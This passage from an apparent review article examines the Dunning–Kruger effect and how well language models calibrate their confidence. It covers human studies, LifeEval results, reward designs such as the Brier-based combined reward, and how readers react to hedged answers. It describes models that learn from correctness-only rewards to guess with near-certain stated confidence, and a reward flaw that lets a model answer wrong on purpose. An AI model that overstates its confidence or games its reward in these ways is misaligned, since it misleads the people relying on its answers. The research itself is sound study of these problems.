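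David Dunning has defended the original explanation. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect and Its Discontents* (2022), he cites a study by Feld and colleagues that sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses and compared their exam results with their own estimates. The effect became somewhat smaller but remained. It also remained when Dunning and others corrected for unreliable test scores. He also describes a resuscitation test that 36 of 95 medical students failed. Only three of the 36 realised they had failed before watching a video of their performance. This result is hard to interpret because Dunning does not report how many of the successful students expected to pass. If nearly all of them did, the students who failed would have been wrong even if they had as much insight as the rest.

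In *Overconfident Defenders of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2022), McIntosh and Della Sala reply that measuring ability separately removes the luck that comes from using one score twice, but they argue that the pattern remains because ability and self-estimates are still imperfectly correlated. They agree that poor performers may often be worse at telling their successes from their failures, but doubt that this causes the overestimation. For some cases, they also accept one of Dunning's psychological explanations, that people can be confident because they apply a wrong rule. Someone who doesn't know how compound interest works may confidently calculate that £100 at 5% grows to £200 in 20 years, when the answer is £265. People who have no rule to apply are more aware that they don't know.

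Dunning also argues that the pattern is real whatever produces it. A 95% confidence figure on answers that are right 40% of the time is equally misleading to users under either explanation. The remedy does depend on the explanation, because recalibration can correct overconfidence but not poor discrimination between right and wrong answers.

### A direct measurement in people

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues measured people's insight directly in *Skill and Self-Knowledge* (2022). They submitted their plan to a journal for review before collecting any data. They gave 151 students and graduates puzzles that involved choosing which of two pieces completed a grid of shapes. They measured skill on 48 puzzles and performance on another 90, so that the same lucky or unlucky answers couldn't affect the measures of both skill and overestimation. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after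 each of the 90 answers, and at the end they estimated how well they had done.

Better performers' confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly, as Kruger and Dunning would predict. But people who know more also have more information to base those ratings on. The researchers therefore used the ratio meta-d′/d′, which corrects for ability at the task, and found no relationship between it and performance. Poor performers were also less confident than good ones, and nearly all of their overestimation came from their low scores.

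McIntosh and colleagues conclude that their results refute Kruger and Dunning's explanation. That conclusion may be too strong, because they tested only 151 people on one kind of puzzle, and especially because the ratio is hard to estimate for people who are close to guessing, whose d′ is near zero. Like Jansen and colleagues, McIntosh and colleagues find that differences in insight explain little of the pattern, but the two groups disagree about whether weak performers process the evidence less well.

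### Problems in the model studies

Ghosh and Panday's conclusion depends largely on the results for Kimi K2, and some of those results look wrong. The model got only 6.6% of the 1,500 four-option questions about everyday situations right, or about 99, which is too few to be bad luck. Guessing would get about 375 right, and luck would rarely change that total by more than 50. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program failed to read many of Kimi K2's answers, or that its responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Its 3.9% on trivia may have the same cause. If the program counted unread answers as wrong, part of Kimi K2's 72-point overconfidence is a scoring error.

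Two of the standard deviations they report are also impossible. A rating $x$ between 0 and 100 can't have a square larger than $100x$, so the standard deviation of ratings with mean $\mu$ can't exceed

$$\sqrt{\mu(100-\mu)}$$

Given its mean, Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence ratings could have a standard deviation of at most 34.7, but the reported figure is 41.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a mean of 99.5, which limits the standard deviation to 7.1, but the reported figure is 16.1. Either some of the recorded ratings were outside the scale or the summary figures are wrong. This undermines the claim that Claude Haiku 4.5 adjusted its confidence to the difficulty of the question, because the evidence offered for it is the large standard deviation.

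The study also gives rank correlations between confidence and correctness, which are less sensitive to outliers. They are 0.17 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.16 for Kimi K2 and 0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the scoring is sound, the least accurate model was about as good as the best-calibrated one at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and the most accurate model was the worst. Kruger and Dunning's explanation predicts the opposite, that less accurate models should be worse at this.

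*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?*, the study of programming languages, reports the same three correlations, with the same p-values, for its 37 languages and for its six models. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there is no real relationship. Six models can be ranked in 720 ways, and only two of those rankings exactly match or reverse a given order. A rank correlation across six models therefore can't have a two-sided p-value below 2/720, or about 0.003, but the paper reports 0.00000002. That value fits a correlation of 0.775 across 37 languages, so the figures for the models are probably a copy of those for the languages. The same correlations appear a third time as the baseline for an experiment on eight languages.

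Even the figures for the languages don't measure a Dunning–Kruger effect, because they compare absolute confidence with relative confidence rather than with accuracy. The difference between the two is also larger in languages where models do well, whereas under the Dunning–Kruger effect overconfidence should fall as performance rises. The paper nevertheless treats a stronger positive correlation between this difference and performance as stronger evidence of the effect, including a rise from 0.775 to 0.921 after the researchers trained models on a single language.

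The paper's plots compare confidence with accuracy, but the relative scores are hard to interpret because they run from 0 to 1 regardless of how many questions the model got right. If a model answered nearly every question correctly, many of its relative scores would still fall well below its accuracy, and it would look underconfident. The plots of absolute confidence avoid this problem and still show more overconfidence in rare languages, but a low $b$ would also produce that result.

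### A test with known difficulty

Questions that differ in difficulty usually differ in subject too, so it is hard to tell whether a model's confidence responds to difficulty or to subject. Prims and Moore avoided this problem in an experiment on people by changing only the margin of error. They asked 183 participants to guess the weights of people in ten photographs. Some participants had to come within 40 pounds for a guess to count as right, and others within 3 pounds. On average, those with the wide margin underestimated their score by 1.9 points out of ten, and those with the narrow margin overestimated theirs by 1.3.

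The direction of the error also depends on whether people estimate their own score or their rank. *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reports that on difficult tasks people overestimate their performance but mistakenly believe they are worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their performance but mistakenly believe they are better than others. In most tests, models estimate only how likely an answer is to be right, so these tests can detect the hard–easy effect but can't show how a model would rank itself.

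Noam Michael, Don Moore and colleagues applied the same idea to models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan in advance, and tested 11 models on six sets of questions. One set, a new test called LifeEval, describes a person by sex and an age they have already reached, such as an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

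The researchers scored each guess with official US life tables. For a person who has reached age $t$, the probability of dying within $r$ years of the guessed age $y$ is

$$\sum_{i=y-r}^{y+r} S_i\,q_i \qquad \text{where} \qquad S_i = \prod_{j=t}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

Here $q_i$ is the chance that someone of that sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, and $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from age $t$ to age $i$. The sum is the true probability that the guess is right, so luck doesn't affect the score. The tables also give the best possible guess for each question and therefore its exact difficulty. The best possible guesses would average 56.8% over the whole test.

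Models were much too confident on the hardest questions, where they had to come within one year of the right answer. Their average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. When the margin was 20 years either way, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. A straight line between these two points has a $b$ of 0.56 and crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at an accuracy of about 66%. The accuracy scores had no random error, so it can't have caused this hard–easy effect. The models didn't adjust their confidence enough for the margin stated in the question.

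Michael and colleagues also measured how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence kept pace with difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that it hardly changed. The results for seven of the models were:

| Model | Type | Score | Mean confidence | ECE | Hard–easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
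| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

These scores are nearly equal, but mean confidence ranges from about 53% to 80%. Differences in accuracy therefore can't explain why Claude Haiku 3 was overconfident by 27 points while Gemini 2.5 Pro was well calibrated. Stated confidence also followed difficulty more closely in reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Its correlation with the true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six chat models.

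This somewhat supports the metacognitive reading, because Claude Haiku 3 was also among the weaker models on most of the other sets. However, models of different ability can get similar scores on LifeEval. The best guess is the same for people of many different ages, so a model needs only a rough idea of life expectancy to score close to the maximum. To state the right confidence, it must also know how widely ages at death vary and work out what share of them falls within the margin. A model may do this badly because it is weak at statistics rather than because it lacks self-knowledge.

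Some models may also have memorised the life tables. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 look for signs of this in the models' written reasoning, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but in none from Claude Haiku 3 or GPT-4o. The hard–easy effect remained when the researchers excluded the responses with such evidence, but this left only 45 responses from DeepSeek-R1 and 35 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is cleaner for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had 692 responses left and a slope of 0.18, while Claude Haiku 3 had 731 and a slope of 0.99. Memorised tables therefore don't explain the whole difference between reasoning and chat models.

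### The same models on other questions

The models' average confidence across all the question sets was 88%, and their accuracy was 79%. They were mostly underconfident on easy science questions and on reading comprehension, and very overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test. On the logic problems, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had almost the same average confidence, 81.5% and 80.9%. But o3 got 96.5% right and was underconfident by 15 points, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 41.9% right and was overconfident by 39 points.

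The eleven models as a group followed the same pattern on this test. Four models got about 96% right, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven averaged 37% accuracy and 78% confidence. A plot of overconfidence against accuracy would show a large Dunning–Kruger effect, with a $b$ of about 0.27. Among the seven weaker models, though, accuracy predicted overconfidence poorly. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B were both right about a third of the time, but DeepSeek-V3 was overconfident by 29 points and Llama by 55. These figures come from only 86 questions, because Michael and colleagues excluded any question for which a model gave no usable response. They also decided after seeing the results to compare overconfidence across the question sets, so that comparison is weaker evidence than the LifeEval results.

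Another set in the study fixed accuracy by having the models rate 1,790 answers supplied by the researchers, 52% of which were true. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own. Average confidence ranged from 54% for o3 to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4, with Claude Haiku 3 at 89%. Claude Sonnet 4 was more overconfident than Claude Haiku 3 here, although it scored higher on every set where the models produced their own answers, so the more capable model is not always better calibrated when accuracy is equal. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models tend to trust answers more when a prompt attributes them to the model, which may explain part of the overconfidence.

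### What would settle the question

Comparing discrimination instead of overconfidence removes the simplest version of the problem, but discrimination also depends on difficulty. Suppose a model takes a four-option test, knows some of the answers, guesses the rest, and always knows when it is guessing. If it knows 80% of the answers, it will get 85% right and have an AUROC of 0.97. If it knows only 20%, it will get 40% right and have an AUROC of 0.75, because half of its right answers are lucky guesses, which are indistinguishable from its wrong ones. Its AUROC falls by 0.22 even though its self-knowledge is perfect in both cases.

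Some of the evidence for the metacognitive reading is therefore weaker. The drop in AUROC that Du and colleagues found in Tamil could come largely from questions the models no longer knew how to answer. The results for specialist medicine are harder to explain this way. Four of the five models had AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.61 there, although a model that was right 40% of the time on four-option questions could in principle reach 0.75. But two of the five discriminated poorly even on the standard medical questions.

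The experiment by Suvarna and colleagues is stronger evidence because every agent judged the same attempts, so the material was equally hard for all of them. It supports the idea that doing a task and judging it draw on the same knowledge, but it doesn't show that poor judgement causes the weaker agents' overconfidence.

A better test would compare models at the same accuracy. *The Persistent Irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* describes an earlier experiment in which McIntosh, Della Sala and their colleagues did this with people. Participants pointed at dots that flashed on a touchscreen. The researchers gave larger dots to people with poor aim and smaller dots to people with good aim, until everyone hit about half of them. The people with poor aim were still worse at judging individual attempts, but they then overestimated their success no more than the others did, so their poorer insight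 had not caused their overestimation.

Researchers could give each model questions that it answers correctly about 60% of the time, with harder questions for stronger models. They could vary the difficulty without changing the subject by changing the margin of error, as LifeEval does. They would need to measure skill on one batch of questions and overconfidence and discrimination on another. Otherwise they would tend to choose questions on which a model had happened to do unusually well or badly. They would also need several dozen models from different developers, because even a perfect ranking of six models is weak evidence and closely related models tend to make the same mistakes.

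If Kruger and Dunning's explanation applies to models, weaker models should still discriminate less well at equal accuracy, and should have a lower ratio of meta-d′ to d′. If poor discrimination causes their overconfidence, they should also remain more overconfident. If difficulty explains the pattern, these differences should disappear. LifeEval and the test with supplied answers suggest that overconfidence may instead vary widely between models and only partly follow ability. In that case, researchers would have to look for the cause in how developers train each model.

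## Where the overconfidence comes from and whether training removes it

Models with almost equal scores on LifeEval differed widely in overconfidence, so developers' choices in training probably matter. Researchers have linked overconfidence to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text; to post-training, in which developers adjust how it answers; and to the tests developers use to compare models.

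### Learning to predict text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why pretraining leads to false statements even if all the training text is true. They compare writing an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of valid answers and random wrong ones, then sorts them by whether the model gives them a high or a low probability. If $m$ is the share that ends up in the wrong group, then

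$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here the error rate is how often the model writes a wrong answer, $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and wrong answers, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is tiny. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. A model that can't recognise wrong birthdays will therefore write them.

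Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

This explains why models make errors, but not why they are overconfident. A model that gives each of 365 dates the same probability is perfectly calibrated, even though any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong and will read like a fact. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4's answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining.

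The confidence that pretrained models state can be poorly calibrated. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B for answers and confidence figures. It got 39.7% of one set of questions right and was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.53. This fits the sceptics' account, in which a model copies how sure people usually sound. Liu and colleagues list a related cause from the literature, training data that rarely contain failure or doubt.

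### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues checked give no points for abstaining, so even a wild guess improves a model's expected score. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for abstaining, but may still score "I don't know" below an answer with invented details.

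Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. One abstains on those 30 and scores 70. The other guesses and scores 76 on average, with 24 wrong answers. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring model will keep the one that guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose that a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold given in the instructions. Answering then earns on average

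$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only if $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) At a threshold of 0.75, the cautious model in the example still scores 70, while the guesser's average falls to 4.

Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold, because a single model could then do best at every threshold. With a hidden penalty, developers have to trade caution against boldness. They also want to change the main tests, arguing that a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

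The argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it would give its guess 95% confidence, because these tests don't score stated confidence. A model that wrote "20% sure" beside every guess would get the same score as one that wrote "95% sure".

### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback could raise confidence more directly. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that sound sure, the LLM learns to sound sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a reward favouring confidence and length over accuracy makes a model more likely to produce detailed fabrications, but doesn't test this claim.

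The clearest evidence concerns answer probabilities. In the chart from OpenAI, GPT-4's calibration was worse after reinforcement learning than before. Kadavath and colleagues found that one temperature adjustment largely corrected a similar problem in another model, which suggests that reinforcement learning distorts the scale of a model's probabilities more than their order. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Cacioli that supports this interpretation. It found nearly identical ability and discrimination in Llama 3 models with and without post-training, though the ratio meta-d′/d′ was slightly lower after post-training, mostly on science questions.

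There is less evidence about stated confidence. Damani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues as finding that models tend to become overconfident after reinforcement learning, even if they were well calibrated before. To correct this, Leng and colleagues include stated confidence when training the reward model. Preference training may well make overconfidence worse, but it can't be the only cause, because the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B was already overconfident.

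### Rewarding correct answers alone

Developers often train reasoning models with a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This brings the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues criticise into the model's training. Damani and colleagues measured the effect of this reward on Qwen2.5-7B. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from different paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer.

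On new questions of this kind, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. Its ECE was 0.37, equal to its error rate, as expected from a model that gives nearly 100% confidence every time. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

The trained model's answer probabilities still helped distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72 on the HotpotQA questions, although the probabilities were much too high. Rewarding correctness alone had left the model with stated confidence that conveyed none of this information.

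### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' alternative also penalises the squared gap between confidence and outcome, known as the Brier score. If $q$ is the model's stated confidence and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong answer at 90% loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

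$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model earns the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, so that $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right.

A reward for calibration alone would fail, because a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and avoid any penalty. Damani and colleagues show that a logarithmic penalty has this flaw even when the model also earns a point for a correct answer. A model that tries to answer correctly and accurately reports a 30% chance of success would lose 0.31 points on average, while a model that deliberately answers wrong and reports 0% would lose nothing.

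They compared the combined reward with the correctness reward, and with a second model trained to estimate whether the first model's answers were right:

| Training on HotpotQA | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on other tasks | AUROC on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
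| Correctness reward plus second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also did best on the other tasks, though its ECE there was still high, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

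The results were less clear when Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 maths problems. The combined reward produced an ECE of 0.10, against 0.26 for the correctness reward. But the second model also had an ECE of 0.10, and it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Another version of the main model was first trained on 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty. It also reached an AUROC of 0.78, but its accuracy on other tasks was 43.8%, below the pretrained model's 47.8%.

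### What reasoning adds

Models trained with the combined reward wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence figure, but the reward improved calibration much more than the analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on other tasks. Its responses on HotpotQA were less than half as long. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on other tasks.

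Reasoning about the question itself has mixed effects. On LifeEval, stated confidence followed difficulty more closely in reasoning models than in chat models. But Liu and colleagues describe a study by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning improved accuracy and harmed discrimination, though only on digit-manipulation tasks. Damani and colleagues cite a study by Mei and colleagues in which deeper reasoning could make models even more overconfident.

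Reasoning can also inflate answer probabilities. A model usually reaches its answer during its reasoning, so the final answer mostly repeats earlier text and gets a high probability whether it is right or wrong.

### What a model learns about its own accuracy

Better calibration scores don't show what a model has learned. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, investigated this with ten small open-weight models. They used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, with either four or ten options, and the models answered without written reasoning. For each question, accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the right option. Yax and colleagues calculated consistency from the same probabilities instead of asking each question repeatedly:

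$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has an accuracy of 0.01 on that question but a consistency of 0.88.

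Yax and colleagues first asked each model to state its chance of answering correctly. These estimates had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. The researchers then added a probe to each model's final layer and trained the probe and model together to predict accuracy before the model answered, much as Kadavath and colleagues had done for P(IK). On topics excluded from the training, the correlation averaged 0.73, and it improved for every model and every set of questions.

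The two correlations are not fully comparable, because 0.04 comes from stated confidence and 0.73 from a probe. Probes can often predict accuracy from the activations of unaltered models, so some of the gain may come from reading activations rather than asking the model. The training also left the adjusted copies unable to answer questions. They could serve as predictors for the original models, but Yax and colleagues did not produce chatbots that state their confidence better.

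The trained confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy on medical questions, but followed accuracy more closely in arithmetic. On medical topics excluded from training, such as ophthalmology, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Its confidence also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, even where its accuracy was close to zero. In arithmetic, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

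Yax and colleagues attribute this difference to how closely the test questions resemble the training questions. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, and the training questions included harder multiplication as well as easy addition and subtraction. The medical training questions included nothing as similar to ophthalmology. The arithmetic-trained models' confidence also followed consistency when they were tested on academic subjects and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as the questions became less like the training questions.

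Early in training, the models' confidence came to track consistency. With more training, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but it still followed consistency on new academic and medical topics. The models had learned their accuracy on familiar material, which didn't help them detect errors elsewhere.

The original probe read the final layer, which the model also uses to compute its answer probabilities, so the probe could have simply copied them. To test this, Yax and colleagues repeated the training with a probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency, so copying can't explain the result. The halfway probe was less accurate overall, with an average correlation of 0.55, and its confidence mostly lost its close match with accuracy in arithmetic.

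Outside familiar subjects, this kind of training can help flag answers that change when a model is asked the same question again, but it misses errors that the model would repeat consistently. Semantic entropy and many probes miss the same errors. The trained confidence is still useful, since consistent answers are usually right on familiar subjects. The result may not apply to large reasoning models, because Yax and colleagues tested only small models that answered immediately.

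### Whether the training carries over

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, are more optimistic. They asked a model a trivia question in one conversation and whether it knew the answer in another. The model earned one point for a right answer and one for judging correctly whether it knew. To train the model, they made copies with small random changes, scored each copy and moved the model towards the changes that scored best.

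Their measure of discrimination compares how often the model says "yes, I know" to questions it gets right and to questions it gets wrong:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{yes rate when right}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{yes rate when wrong})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 means chance performance, and Park and colleagues treat 1 as moderate. Training raised the score of Qwen2.5 3B from 0.29 to 1.02, and four other small models reached scores between 0.89 and 0.94.

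The improvement carried over to a new prompt that told the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5 3B made the right choice between answering and abstaining on 78.1% of questions, up from 59.9%.

Park and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5 1.5B a set of invented facts, then trained its self-judgement on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They conclude that the model was drawing on its internal state, because it couldn't have known these names from its earlier training. But the share of correct yes-or-no judgements fell from 53.9% to 49.0%. Since the model got 51.1% of the answers right, that share is compatible with a positive d′ only if it said "no" to almost every question, including nearly all those about facts it had learned. The d′ of 0.65 must therefore depend on very few "yes" replies.

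These results are compatible with those of Yax and colleagues. A model that said "yes" whenever one answer clearly dominated would score better on most of Park and colleagues' tests, even though it would also say "yes" to errors it always repeats. To tell whether a model had learned more than this, researchers would have to score those errors separately.

Discrimination seems to carry over to new tasks better than calibration. In the HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues, the model trained with the combined reward had an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on other tasks, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. P(IK) had shown a similar pattern. A trained model's confidence may still help rank its answers on a new kind of task, but its percentages need to be tested again.

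### Whether more capable models are less overconfident

Mean confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most 5 percentage points on average. Greater capability therefore limits average overconfidence even if the model is no better at recognising its errors. This is roughly what happened to Qwen2.5-7B when Damani and colleagues rewarded it for correctness alone. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell as its accuracy rose, but its stated confidence became useless for finding the remaining errors.

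Developers report progress mainly on hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, reports significantly fewer hallucinations in GPT-5. Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the technical report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model did better than any earlier Claude on nearly every measure of honesty, a category that includes expressing appropriate uncertainty. A lower hallucination rate means a model makes fewer false statements, but it doesn't show how confident the model is in those it still makes.

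Park and colleagues measured accuracy and discrimination separately in three commercial models. The small trained Qwen model is included for comparison:

| Model | Accuracy on trivia | Said it knew the answer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 82.2% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 96.3% | 0.68 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 92.6% | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after training | 51.2% | 51.4% | 1.02 |

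Gemini 3 Flash was much more accurate than the small Qwen model but worse at judging which questions it could answer correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was underconfident, so high accuracy doesn't always come with overconfidence. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the commercial models, because they made fewer errors, and those may have been the hardest to recognise. But newer models still make confident errors, as GPT-6 Sol's results on unanswerable medical questions showed.

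A model that forecasts well may still be unable to recognise its own errors. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance is describing uncertainty about the world, and can often base the figure on how frequently similar events have happened, whereas someone trying to recall a birthday has to judge whether their own memory is right. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, was well calibrated about life expectancy on LifeEval but badly overconfident about its own answers to logic problems.

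Liu and colleagues report that larger models usually have better metacognition, but their evidence comes mostly from models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and commercial models of unknown size. In some families of reasoning models, the smallest model had the best discrimination. Greater capability alone probably reduces average overconfidence, but mainly because the models make fewer errors. There is stronger evidence for changing the reward. On HotpotQA, models trained with the combined reward had much better discrimination than models of the same size and almost the same accuracy trained with the correctness reward.

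## Whether people follow a model's confidence or defer to it regardless

A model that states its confidence accurately only helps readers who take that confidence into account. Some researchers think people rely too heavily on models because most answers express no doubt, and that honest expressions of doubt would correct this. Others think people defer to any fluent answer, even if it includes a few words of doubt. If the first group is right, developers could reduce over-reliance considerably just by changing how models word their answers.

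### What readers infer from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to judge answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Each participant read 40 answers, most of them with an explanation by the model, and estimated the chance that each was right. Participants couldn't see the answer probabilities, which the researchers used as the model's own confidence. (For trivia questions, they used P(True).)

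Readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when given the explanations that models write by default. Their judgments had AUROCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how accurate the models were, partly because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers selected similar numbers of questions at most levels of model confidence. This included many hard questions, so the models were only 50% to 55% accurate, and someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would have expected better. It is harder to attribute readers' poor discrimination between right and wrong answers to this selection, because it gave them a wide range of easy and hard questions to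 tell apart.

In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers' confidence fell with each step down this scale, for all three models. Readers were also more confident after long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) than after short ones (about 34 words), and least confident after a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". But the extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

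Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They had assigned the wording at random, so some low-confidence answers happened to begin with "I am not sure" and some high-confidence ones with "I am sure". When they kept only the ratings of these matched answers, readers' calibration and discrimination came closer to the model's. This is a simulation, since no participant used a model whose wording always matched its confidence. The benefit might be larger in real use, because participants could not learn to trust wording that was assigned at random.

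Matched wording did not improve the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with. An expression of doubt is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or leave the question open.

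### Hedged wording in different languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed hard geography questions to 45 bilingual speakers for each of three languages (French, German and Japanese). Half the questions were in English and half in the other language. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI's response, such as "I think it's...", and said whether they would rely on it or look up the answer themselves.

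People relied most on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is...", which don't indicate confidence. They relied less on strong openings such as "I am 100% sure it is", and least on hedged ones. Models rarely state their confidence unless a prompt asks for it, so people place the most trust in the style that models use by default. Telling a model to avoid words like "definitely" would therefore do little good unless the model also hedged its doubtful answers.

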